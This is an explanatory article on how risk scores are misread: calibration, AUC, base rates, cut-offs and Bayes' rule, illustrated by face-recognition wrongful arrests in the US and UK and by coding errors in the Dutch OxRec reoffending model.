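# How misread scores and ignored base rates cause harm when models are deployed

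## What does a risk score tell the person who receives it?

A risk score is a number or label that a predictive model gives to a case, usually a person, to indicate how likely some event is. Lenders use scores to estimate who will default on a loan, courts and prisons to estimate who will be arrested again, hospitals to find patients who are about to get worse, and employers to guess which applicants will do well. The model learns from records of past cases with known outcomes and applies the patterns in those records to new cases. Whoever acts on the score, whether a judge, a nurse, a loan officer or another piece of software, usually gets only a number, a word such as "high", or a colour, and not the model or the records behind it.

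When a risk score is a probability, a score of 20% means that about 20 in every 100 such cases will have the event. Many scores are not probabilities, though they can look like them. Cen, Siderius and colleagues point out in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* that the outputs of many popular neural networks are taken for probabilities simply because they fall between 0 and 1. Even when a score is a probability, the reader may not know what it is a probability of. The paper lists five readings of "a 20 percent chance of rain in Boston", including rain for a fifth of the day and rain on 20 out of 100 days like this one.

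### From the training data to the screen

Since 2016, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect. The meaning of its score can become distorted at several points before it reaches them.

A risk score gives the recipient an estimated probability of the event recorded in the training data. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county's tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The training data therefore record removals, which the county and the designers treat as a sign that the child may be harmed, as the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* explains. But a court may remove a child who would have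 been safe, and harm that nobody reports does not appear in the data.

Training can also distort the probabilities. When an event is rare, a model can be right nearly every time by always answering "no", so engineers often balance the training data. They delete cases without the event, duplicate cases with it, or synthesise new ones until the two kinds are equally frequent. Nothing suggests that Allegheny's developers did this. The resulting probabilities suit a population in which half the people have the event, and are far too high for the real one. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing. Balancing hardly changed the models' ability to rank patients, but it worsened their Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, by 0.029 to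 0.080. That is a large change, since predicting 10% for everyone when an event strikes 10% of patients gives a Brier score of only 0.09. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, had already found the same overestimation in logistic regression. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the best-known balancing method, cites simulations in which later correction could not always repair the damage.

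Allegheny's staff see a score from 0 to 20. A 15 does not mean a 15% chance or 15 chances in 20, and in one testing sample about one child in eight was removed within two years. Criminal justice tools more often show a word. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of such tools, notes that a developer might attach "high risk" to every probability from 50% to 99%. The words "low, medium, high" can also mislead by themselves when the event is rare, as with failure to appear in court, for which the study gives a rate of 4.9%.

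Some risk scores are not estimates of probability. A Dutch profiling system for student grants multiplied a factor for the type of education by the sum of two other factors, based on age and distance from the parents' home, to give scores of up to 180. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reproduces the scheme, which classed any student scoring 80 or above as "very high risk" of receiving a grant improperly. A score of 80 is a position on a scale that somebody designed, and only a comparison with outcomes could show how many students with that score had broken the rules.

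### An invented hospital

The vocabulary for all this is easier to learn on one set of numbers. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 will develop a certain infection. The *base rate*, meaning how common the event is in the population the model scores, is 20%. The model gives each patient one of four probabilities:

| Probability given | Patients | Patients who develop the infection |
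|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 50% | 140 | 70 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 |
| 4% | 700 | 28 |

These probabilities are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that 90% of the patients given a 90% risk fall ill, and likewise for the other rows of the table. But calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a 20% risk would be just as well calibrated, but it would not show which patients were more likely to fall ill.

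Such a model would lack *discrimination*, the ability to rank patients who will fall ill above patients who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who will develop the infection has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who will not, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.89.

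Nurses cannot give every patient extra care, so the hospital sets a *cut-off*, a score above which a patient is flagged. With a cut-off of 30%, the model flags the top two groups, which contain 240 patients. They include 160 of the 200 patients who will develop the infection, so the *sensitivity* is 80%. They also include 80 of the 800 who will stay well, so the *false positive rate* is 10%. The *positive predictive value* is 67%, because 160 of the 240 flagged patients develop the infection.

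Confusing sensitivity with positive predictive value causes a lot of trouble. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference in terms of time. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the outcome who were flagged, but nobody knows the outcome when the flag appears. Positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, so it starts from what the nurse knows.

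It also depends heavily on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose two more hospitals install the model, and that sensitivity and false positive rate stay at 80% and 10%, but the infection is rarer there. Per 1,000 patients:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
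|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

A salesman could describe the product in the same words at all three hospitals, even though more than nine in ten flags at the last one would be false alarms.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

If the model in the first hospital halved every probability, the four groups would get 45%, 25%, 10% and 2%. The patients' ranking would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.89. But the probabilities would add up to 100 expected infections, half the actual 200. With the cut-off still at 30%, the model would flag only the top group, and sensitivity would fall from 80% to 45%.

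The same thing can happen with a model that ranks perfectly. In *The Misuse of AUC*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) take a model with an AUC of 1 and halve its scores. The AUC is still 1, but people at medium risk move into the low-risk group and people at high risk move into the medium-risk group.

This problem occurs in real models too. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUC would have picked NICE Framingham, which would send nearly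 twice as many men for treatment because it overestimates their risk.

Many agencies nevertheless choose tools by AUC, and this is the main complaint of Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. Their fullest example is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to sort federal prisoners by risk of reoffending, and which affects their chances of earning earlier release. Its 2019 development report used AUC as the primary measure and called PATTERN "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were roughly 15% higher than the other tools' average. Yet of the men in PATTERN's training data whom the current version would label "high risk" on its scale for violent reoffending, 35% were re-arrested or returned to custody. The department has conceded that AUC gives no information about the accuracy of the high-risk label.

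Nearly equal AUCs for different racial groups do not show that the tool is racially neutral, though a later report called it neutral on that basis. Halving only one group's scores would leave the AUC within that group unchanged, but its members would then get far fewer flags than equally risky people in the other group.

People also disagree about what counts as a good AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues found an education report in which 0.70 counted as a sign of strong fit, and a report in which the hiring-software company HireVue said that any AUC above 0.60 separated two classes "fairly well".

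Part of their critique is open to dispute. They argue that AUC becomes a noisy guide to accuracy when the event is rare, and they convert PATTERN's AUC for violent reoffending into an error rate of about 7.5%. That conversion assumes that every kind of misclassification is equally likely, which is unlikely to hold for any particular tool. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2024 guidance, see no grounds for calling AUC misleading, even for rare events, because it properly measures ranking. But they add that no AUC value makes a model "useful", so the two sides are close on the practical question. Ranking matters most when capacity is fixed. If the hospital has 50 isolation rooms and will fill them regardless, it needs to know which 50 patients are at greatest risk, and halving every probability would still identify the same ones. If it has to decide whether a given patient's risk is high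 enough to act on, it needs an accurate probability.

Researchers seldom check that probability. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy and AUC were the most common metrics. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, which, unlike them, penalises wrong probabilities.

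### Where the cut-off belongs

How high is high enough depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision for that patient, and let *p* be the probability that the patient will develop the infection. Flagging the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Leaving the patient unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

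(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

and solving for *p* gives the rule: flag when *p* exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. In the invented hospital, a 10% cut-off flags 300 patients, with 128 false alarms and 28 misses. Counting each miss as nine false alarms, the total is 380. The earlier cut-off of 30% produced 80 false alarms and 40 misses, for a total of 440.

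Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived cut-offs for testing and treating patients from the benefits and risks of each. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave machine learning the standard version of this approach and pointed out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a very large card payment that is probably legitimate.

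The harms of a wrong decision need not be financial, and reasonable people will weigh them differently. For ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, the usual cut-off for more extensive surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues report that the cut-offs clinicians in several countries would accept range from 5% to 40%, or from nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one down to one and a half. Any cut-off implies a trade-off of this kind, even if nobody has stated it. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues conclude that choosing a cut-off is a policy decision. The history of PATTERN supports their conclusion, since the Justice Department has repeatedly moved its cut-offs, in part to reduce racial disparities.

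The rule works only if *p* is a calibrated probability. If a model reports half the true risk, a patient with a real risk of 16% gets a score of 8% and falls below a 10% cut-off. ADNEX underestimated risk less severely in a test on 894 women, where 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. With a miss again counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off in that sample was 6% instead of 10%. To correct for such errors, a hospital needs enough local outcome data to find a better cut-off by trial or to recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its outputs to match the frequencies observed there.

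Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 blog post that acting on a calibrated probability as if it were the true probability is the best policy only for someone who knows nothing else about the case. A doctor who has just examined the patient usually knows more. Calibration is also a property of groups, so it cannot show that the number for one patient was the best anyone could have given.

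### Four errors, three grades of evidence

Four errors recur in the documented cases from courts, lenders, hospitals and employers.

- Taking a score for a probability, as a caseworker would who read 15 on a 20-point scale as three chances in four.
- Miscalibration, where the score does claim to be a probability and the claim is wrong, as with NICE Framingham.
- Base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its score or test result while ignoring how common the event is. A nurse in the 1% hospital who treats every flag as a probable infection is making this error.
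- A badly placed cut-off, where even sound probabilities lead to more misses or more false alarms than the people responsible would defend if someone asked them.

They often come together, since a miscalibrated score shifts the effect of any cut-off that somebody applies to it.

An error in a risk score does not always harm someone, and the evidence of harm varies in strength. In some cases, records link people's loss of money, liberty or health to the use of a score. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an essay on failed deployments, describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an algorithm's correlations to wrongly accuse 30,000 parents of fraud, often demanding that they repay very large sums. The prime minister and cabinet resigned. The harm is easier to establish than how much of the blame belongs to the algorithm and how much to officials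 who required no other evidence.

In other cases, plaintiffs, journalists or campaigners allege harm that no court or study has established. Wisconsin schools use a model to predict which pupils will drop out. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite reporters who found that its "high risk" labels were often false and stigmatised students. They also cite a study that measured graduation rates and found no effect, but the evidence of stigma comes from journalists' accounts.

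The remaining grade covers cases where an error has been shown but its effect has not been measured. Toronto used a tool to predict when its beaches were safe for swimming, and its developer advertised accuracy above 90%. That figure alone means little, since declaring every beach safe every day would be 90% accurate if one day in ten were unsafe. On most of the days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open based on the tool's assessments. The essay gives no count of swimmers who fell ill. City officials replied that a human always made the final decision, but did not answer when asked how often that human had overruled the tool.

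## Why can an accurate test be wrong about most of the people it flags?

In the third invented hospital, where 1% of patients develop the infection, the model is right about 899 of every 1,000 patients, but most of its flags are false alarms. It wrongly flags 10% of the 990 patients who stay well, or 99 people, and correctly flags 80% of the 10 who fall ill, or 8 people.

The calculation is easier in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Among flagged patients, the odds of infection are the correct flags divided by the false alarms:

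odds after a flag = (sensitivity × *b*) / (false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

Splitting that fraction in two gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds, *b* / (1 − *b*), come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, or how many times more likely a flag is for someone with the event than for someone without it. At all three hospitals it is 80% / 10%, or 8. Where the base rate is 20%, a flag moves the odds from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 67%. Where the base rate is 1%, it moves them from 1:99 to 8:99, or 7.5%. The flag is equally strong evidence in both places, and the probabilities differ only because the prior odds do.

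The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned of this problem in 1955, in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*. One of their examples was a questionnaire for army recruits that flagged 55% of the men who would adjust badly to service and 19% of the rest. If 5% of recruits adjust badly, then out of 10,000 men the questionnaire correctly flags 275 and wrongly flags 1,805, so only 13% of the men it flags would adjust badly. Predictions based on the questionnaire would be right 80% of the time, whereas predicting that every man would adjust well would be right 95% of the time.

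A flag makes an event more likely than not only if the prior odds times the likelihood ratio exceed 1. The questionnaire's likelihood ratio is 55/19, or about 2.9, so a flagged recruit is more likely than not to break down only if the base rate is above 26%. This threshold treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and an army that feared breakdowns more than losing recruits might reasonably use the questionnaire anyway. It would still turn away about seven men who would have coped for each one who would have broken down. The same arithmetic applies to lie-detector screening of employees and to flags for violence before trial. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people do this arithmetic correctly.

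### Correcting a probability for a different base rate

Bayes' rule can also correct the probabilities of a model trained on artificially balanced data. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of cases with and without an event gives someone a probability of 0.90, but the event happens to only 2% of people. The prior odds in the training data were 1:1, so the model's odds of 9:1 equal the likelihood ratio. The real prior odds are 2:98, or 1:49. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 9:49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 15.5%.

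For any pair of base rates,

corrected odds = model's odds × (real prior odds / prior odds in the training data).

Elkan's 2001 paper on cost-sensitive learning contains an equivalent formula. If the real base rate is 2%, an output of 0.50 from the balanced model corresponds to a 2% risk, and an output of 0.98 corresponds to a 50% risk. A hospital that left the cut-off at 0.50 would flag everyone with above-average risk.

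The correction works only if the model's probabilities match the outcome rates in its training data and only the base rate has changed. If infections at a new hospital are milder and harder to spot, the likelihood ratio changes too, and the hospital needs local outcomes to recalibrate the model.

### Searching 19 million faces

Police face searches have a lower base rate than hospital tests. Detectives start with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, called the *probe image*. Software compares it with a *gallery* of photos of known people. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, the software finds the face, turns its features into a numerical template, and calculates a *similarity score* between that template and each template in the gallery. The most similar photos form a *candidate list*, ranked by score. The National Physical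 Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains that whoever configures the search sets the maximum number of candidates and the cut-off, which is the minimum score a candidate must reach. Without a cut-off, a search for someone who is not in the gallery still returns a full list of the wrong people.

A similarity score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. The laboratory's test happened to include a pair of identical twins, and comparisons between them produced scores typical of two photos of one person. Manufacturers also choose their own scales. Cut-offs for the Cognitec software that British police use lie between 0 and 1, so they are easy to mistake for percentages. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* gives cut-offs between 3052 and 3981 for the Idemia algorithm that is due to replace Cognitec's.

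The probability also depends on how many faces the software has compared. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photos of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. Suppose there is an even chance that the suspect is in the database, and the software always finds him if he is but also makes one false match per million comparisons. A search then produces, on average, about 19 false candidates and 0.5 true ones. The chance that any one candidate is the suspect is 0.5/19.5, or about 2.6%.

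Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before the search, the chance that a given photo shows the suspect is half of 1 in 19 million, or 1 in 38 million. The likelihood ratio is a million, which is enormous, but it brings the odds only to 1:38. Even if the police knew that the suspect was in the gallery, a candidate would have just a 5% chance of being him. (In practice the first name on the list deserves more suspicion than the twentieth, and the 2.5% is an average over all of them.)

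The laboratory's measurements allow a rougher but more realistic estimate. In a test gallery of about 180,000 photos, with a cut-off of 0.80, the software found 99% of the people who were in the gallery and returned a wrong candidate in 2.7% of searches for people who were not. If there were an even chance that the suspect was in the gallery, a candidate who passed the cut-off would be the right person about 95% of the time. The national gallery is more than 100 times larger. If false matches grow in proportion, each search would produce about three, and a candidate who passed the same cut-off would be the right person only about 15% of the time. The real figure depends on who is in the gallery and how clear the probe image is.

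Alerts for a rare target can still be reliable if false alerts are much rarer than correct ones. In live face recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. Fewer than one passer-by in a thousand triggered a correct alert, but false alerts were about 200 times rarer.

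### What the officers saw

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police did little to identify him for about five months and then arranged a face search, according to an ACLU of Michigan complaint reported by Michigan Public (2020). The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says that police sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned a possible match to Robert Williams. Officers treated the possible match as an identification. In January 2020 they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. The prosecutor later apologised and said that the police investigation had not justified the case (PBS, *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*).

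Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, agreeing to pay him $300,000 and change how its police use face search (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Its officers may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a search result. According to The Gander, they also may not arrest anyone on the strength of a photo lineup generated from a search. The lineup rule matters because the software has already picked, from millions of people, the one who looks most like the thief, so a witness may well pick the same person even if he is innocent.

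Williams's case was the first to become public. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) later found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people with no evidence besides a face search match, according to the summary in Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). In most cases officers had not checked basic facts such as alibis, and some had ignored contrary evidence, including DNA. Police treated the software's "match" recommendations as evidence of guilt, according to the Post's account of the project in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. All eight people then known to have been wrongfully arrested told the Post of lasting damage, such as lost jobs and missed loan payments, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

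The arrests have continued. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota, and Beau Burgess, whom police in Orlando, Florida, arrested that August. Such cases prove harm but cannot show how often a search leads to the wrong person, because correct arrests made just as carelessly do not end in lawsuits, and some people who were wrongly arrested may never learn that software picked them out.

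In South Wales, a member of the public reported a stalker and gave police a picture of the stalker. An officer ran it through the force's software, which placed a Black man 32nd on the candidate list with a score of 37.3%. One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, an account by the man's barristers, says that this was well below the "reasonable score level" of 70%. The operator still named him as a possible match. Police handcuffed him, searched his home and car, copied data from his devices and ran immigration checks on him, although he is British. After about 13 hours, his solicitor asked to see the picture and saw at once that it showed someone else. The force settled in November 2025.

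The 37.3% cannot have been a probability, though the barristers call it a "probability score". The 31 candidates above him must have scored at least as high. If those scores were the probabilities that 32 different people were the man in the picture, they would add up to nearly 12 or more, but the total cannot exceed 1 because only one of them could be that man.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a hundred miles away. A facial recognition search of the Police National Database had matched him with security footage. Choudhury told Wilding and Booth (*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*) that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day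 of the burglary, but police kept him in custody for almost ten hours.

Choudhury was not the suspect, but Thames Valley Police say their investigating officers had compared the images themselves and judged that he was. They have apologised for his distress and conceded that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Choudhury is claiming damages, but the police deny that the arrest was unlawful.

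### Britain's disputed cut-off

By the time of Choudhury's arrest, police chiefs had known for 16 months that the national database's software was more likely to return wrong candidates for some groups. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reconstructs the events from internal documents. In September 2024 a National Physical Laboratory review found more incorrect matches when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher cut-off that greatly reduced the difference. The share of searches that returned any potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

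For its published report, dated October 2025, the laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a gallery that contained equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups. The last four columns give the share of searches for people outside the gallery that returned at least one wrong candidate.

| Cut-off | People in the gallery found | Wrong candidate returned, everyone | Black women | White women | White men |
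|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The 9.9% figure is based on 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it is imprecise, but the gap between it and 0.1% is far too large to be chance. False matches affect innocent people in the gallery, not the suspects in the probe images. These people resemble the suspects and are usually of the same sex and ethnicity.

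Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.70 finds another 2.4% of the suspects who are in the database, but it raises the share of searches for absent suspects that return a wrong candidate from 0.2% to almost a third. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off forces now use. However, according to the Home Office's summary, the success rate at the operational setting is over 99%. In the laboratory's test, only cut-offs of 0.80 or below reached 99%, which suggests that forces use a cut-off in that range.

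Forces saw the fall from 56% to 14% as a loss of leads, and documents from the chiefs' council describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit". Many of the lists that disappeared may have contained only lookalikes, since even a cut-off of 0.90 kept 92% of the correct matches in the laboratory. But the laboratory used good photographs, and true matches from blurred security footage are likely to score lower. The higher cut-off therefore probably removed some real suspects from the results too.

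Only records of what happened to each candidate could show how many were false matches, and police forces have published few such records. In Scotland, 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24 led to 57 positive matches or leads, or 1.5%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). That suggests a low yield even at the more generous cut-off, although the commissioner says that poor-quality Scottish custody photos limit what searches can find.

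The Home Office and the police defend the system mainly by arguing that people check its results. A trained operator looks at every candidate, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and both are supposed to seek other evidence before anyone acts. After the laboratory's findings, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the software. Cognitec told Biometric Update that the police run an old version of its software and that later versions have greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

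The Home Office has also bought the Idemia algorithm. In the laboratory's test, it found everyone in the gallery and returned no wrong candidates for any group at the cut-offs Biometric Update reports. That is an impressive result, but it doesn't rule out errors in use. The old software also returned no wrong candidates in 3,914 searches at a cut-off of 0.90, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a gallery 100 times larger would produce a wrong candidate in roughly one search in twelve.

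In late 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces will be able to introduce the algorithm "from next year". The announcement also promises a specific law and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics in England and Wales as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he pointed out that the plan does not yet settle what the watchdog's oversight will involve or whether the watchdog will have enough resources.

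The inspectorate published its findings a week after the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that inspectors found some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a potential match, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results and acted inappropriately. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, replied that the police remained committed to using it responsibly and proportionately.

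### If a candidate is only a lead

Police can reasonably reply that nobody expects most people on a list of leads to be guilty, and that a list of 20 names that may include a rapist is much better than no list. In the illustrative search, the software cuts the odds against each candidate from 38 million to 1 down to 38 to 1, which no detective could do by hand. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* summarizes the lesson of the Post's investigation as "FRT doesn't arrest people, police do". According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

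The argument is sound if the police gather enough other evidence before they do anything that would harm an innocent person. They can use Bayes' rule to work out how much they need. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all burglars live within ten miles of the house they burgle, and that 1 in 100 false candidates lives that close. Living nearby then has a likelihood ratio of 50, which raises the odds that a candidate is the burglar from 1:38 to 50:38, a probability of 57%. That justifies more enquiries but probably not an arrest. Living farther away roughly halves a candidate's odds. Choudhury lived a hundred miles from the burglary, and his alibi should have lowered the odds much further.

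Multiplying likelihood ratios like this works only when the new evidence does not depend on the old. Where the burglar lives meets that condition, because it has nothing to do with how his face compares with a photo. An officer's comparison of the two faces is a weaker check, because the search has already selected people who resemble the suspect, and an officer who looks for a resemblance will often find one. Counting the software's match and the officer's agreement as two separate pieces of evidence makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

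A careful look at the images can still rule people out. The South Wales man's solicitor could tell from a glance at the picture that it was not him. Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him knew he was the wrong man once they had compared the images. But police had made the same comparison before arresting each man, and it did not prevent either arrest. Forces relied on this safeguard when they argued for the lower cut-off.

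The harm a false candidate causes therefore depends on what investigators do next, and that affects where the cut-off should be. If officers always found independent evidence before an arrest, a false candidate would do little more than waste their time, and a low cut-off could be sensible. Where they do not, some of the harm falls on innocent people, and more heavily on the groups for whom the software makes more mistakes. In its documents, the chiefs' council weighs the bias against "operational effectiveness", but nobody had counted how many people the police had questioned because of a false match.

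Even a brief arrest can make a later one more likely. Choudhury was in the gallery only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and kept his photo when they released him without charge. They took another photo in January 2026. Wilding (2026) notes in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that a judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photos of suspects released without charge. Wilding also notes that a biometrics commissioner found forces still keeping most custody images indefinitely in 2021.

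Searches of the national database grew from 3,360 in 2014 to 85,000 in 2022. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that in 2025 the same inspectorate urged forces to search the database before closing any investigation in which they have a suspect's image. Each search exposes everyone in the gallery to another chance of a false match.

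## What goes wrong when the justice system scores the risk of reoffending?

When police in the Netherlands arrest someone, the public prosecutor can ask the probation service for advice, which includes an estimate of how likely the person is to reoffend. From 2018 until February 2026, probation officers got part of that estimate from OxRec, a model developed at the University of Oxford, which they used about 44,000 times a year. The officer entered thirteen characteristics, such as age, sex, income and drug use, and OxRec returned the probability of reoffending within one year and within two. It gave separate probabilities for any crime and for violent crime, with a label for each. For any crime, "low" meant below 30%, "medium" 30% to 50%, and "high" above 50%. For violent crime, the boundaries were 10% and 30%. The software put the results straight into the officer's report, which went to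 the prosecutor or the court.

OxRec never gave a correct probability, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report that the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published on 12 February 2026. The probation service stopped using the model the same day.

### Swapped formulas and Swedish prisoners

OxRec adds up a coefficient for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability, using one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The probation service's software swapped the two formulas, so it overestimated the risk of non-prisoners and underestimated the risk of prisoners. The software also wrongly classed anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner, but because of the swap, these people got the correct formula, the one for prisoners.

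The software also used the wrong coefficient for drug problems when predicting the risk of any crime, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. OxRec is a Cox regression, a model in which each characteristic multiplies the rate of reoffending by *e* raised to the power of its coefficient. A drug problem should therefore multiply the rate by 1.77, but the software multiplied it by 1.67. For someone whose risk would be 40% without a drug problem, a standard Cox model would then give about 57% instead of nearly 60%. The error was small, but it lowered the predicted risk for every drug user.

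The tool would have had problems even with correct code. The developers estimated the coefficients from 37,100 Swedish prisoners who were in custody at some point between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also scored unconvicted suspects and people who had never been to prison. Eleven of the thirteen characteristics were also defined differently in the two countries. In the Swedish data, having a job meant paid work, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

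Before the launch, the developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. They used more drugs than the Swedish prisoners and had committed more violent offences, yet they reoffended less, and the model greatly overestimated their risk. The developers recalibrated it by lowering everyone's probability in the same way until the average matched the observed rate, but they kept the relative weight of each characteristic from Sweden. If unemployment matters less in the Netherlands, for example, the recalibrated model will overestimate the risk for unemployed people and underestimate it for people with jobs. The model was also worse at ranking people by risk in the Dutch test, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

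The Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the developers dropped that variable by assuming nobody had such an illness. The assumption does little harm in a test of average risk across a population, but it makes the probability too low in a report about one man with psychosis, and the officer had no way to enter the diagnosis. The Dutch version also left out migrant background, to avoid unequal treatment, and gave everyone 30.75% of its coefficient because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migrant background. To remove a variable properly, the developers would have had to re-estimate all the other coefficients, because each one depends on which others are in the model.

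### How many people got the wrong label?

To measure the combined effect of the coding errors and the two missing variables, the inspectors calculated the risk for each of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, once with the intended model and once with the probation service's version.

| Prediction | Same category | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
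| Violent crime | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The swap did less damage to the violence predictions because the two formulas differ less there.

These are percentages of possible profiles, and each profile counts once, however rare it is among real suspects, so the simulation cannot show that 21% of the people the service assessed got the wrong label. But the inspectorate said in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), that the errors had led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of the recommendations, and a member of parliament later cited the same fraction to the government.

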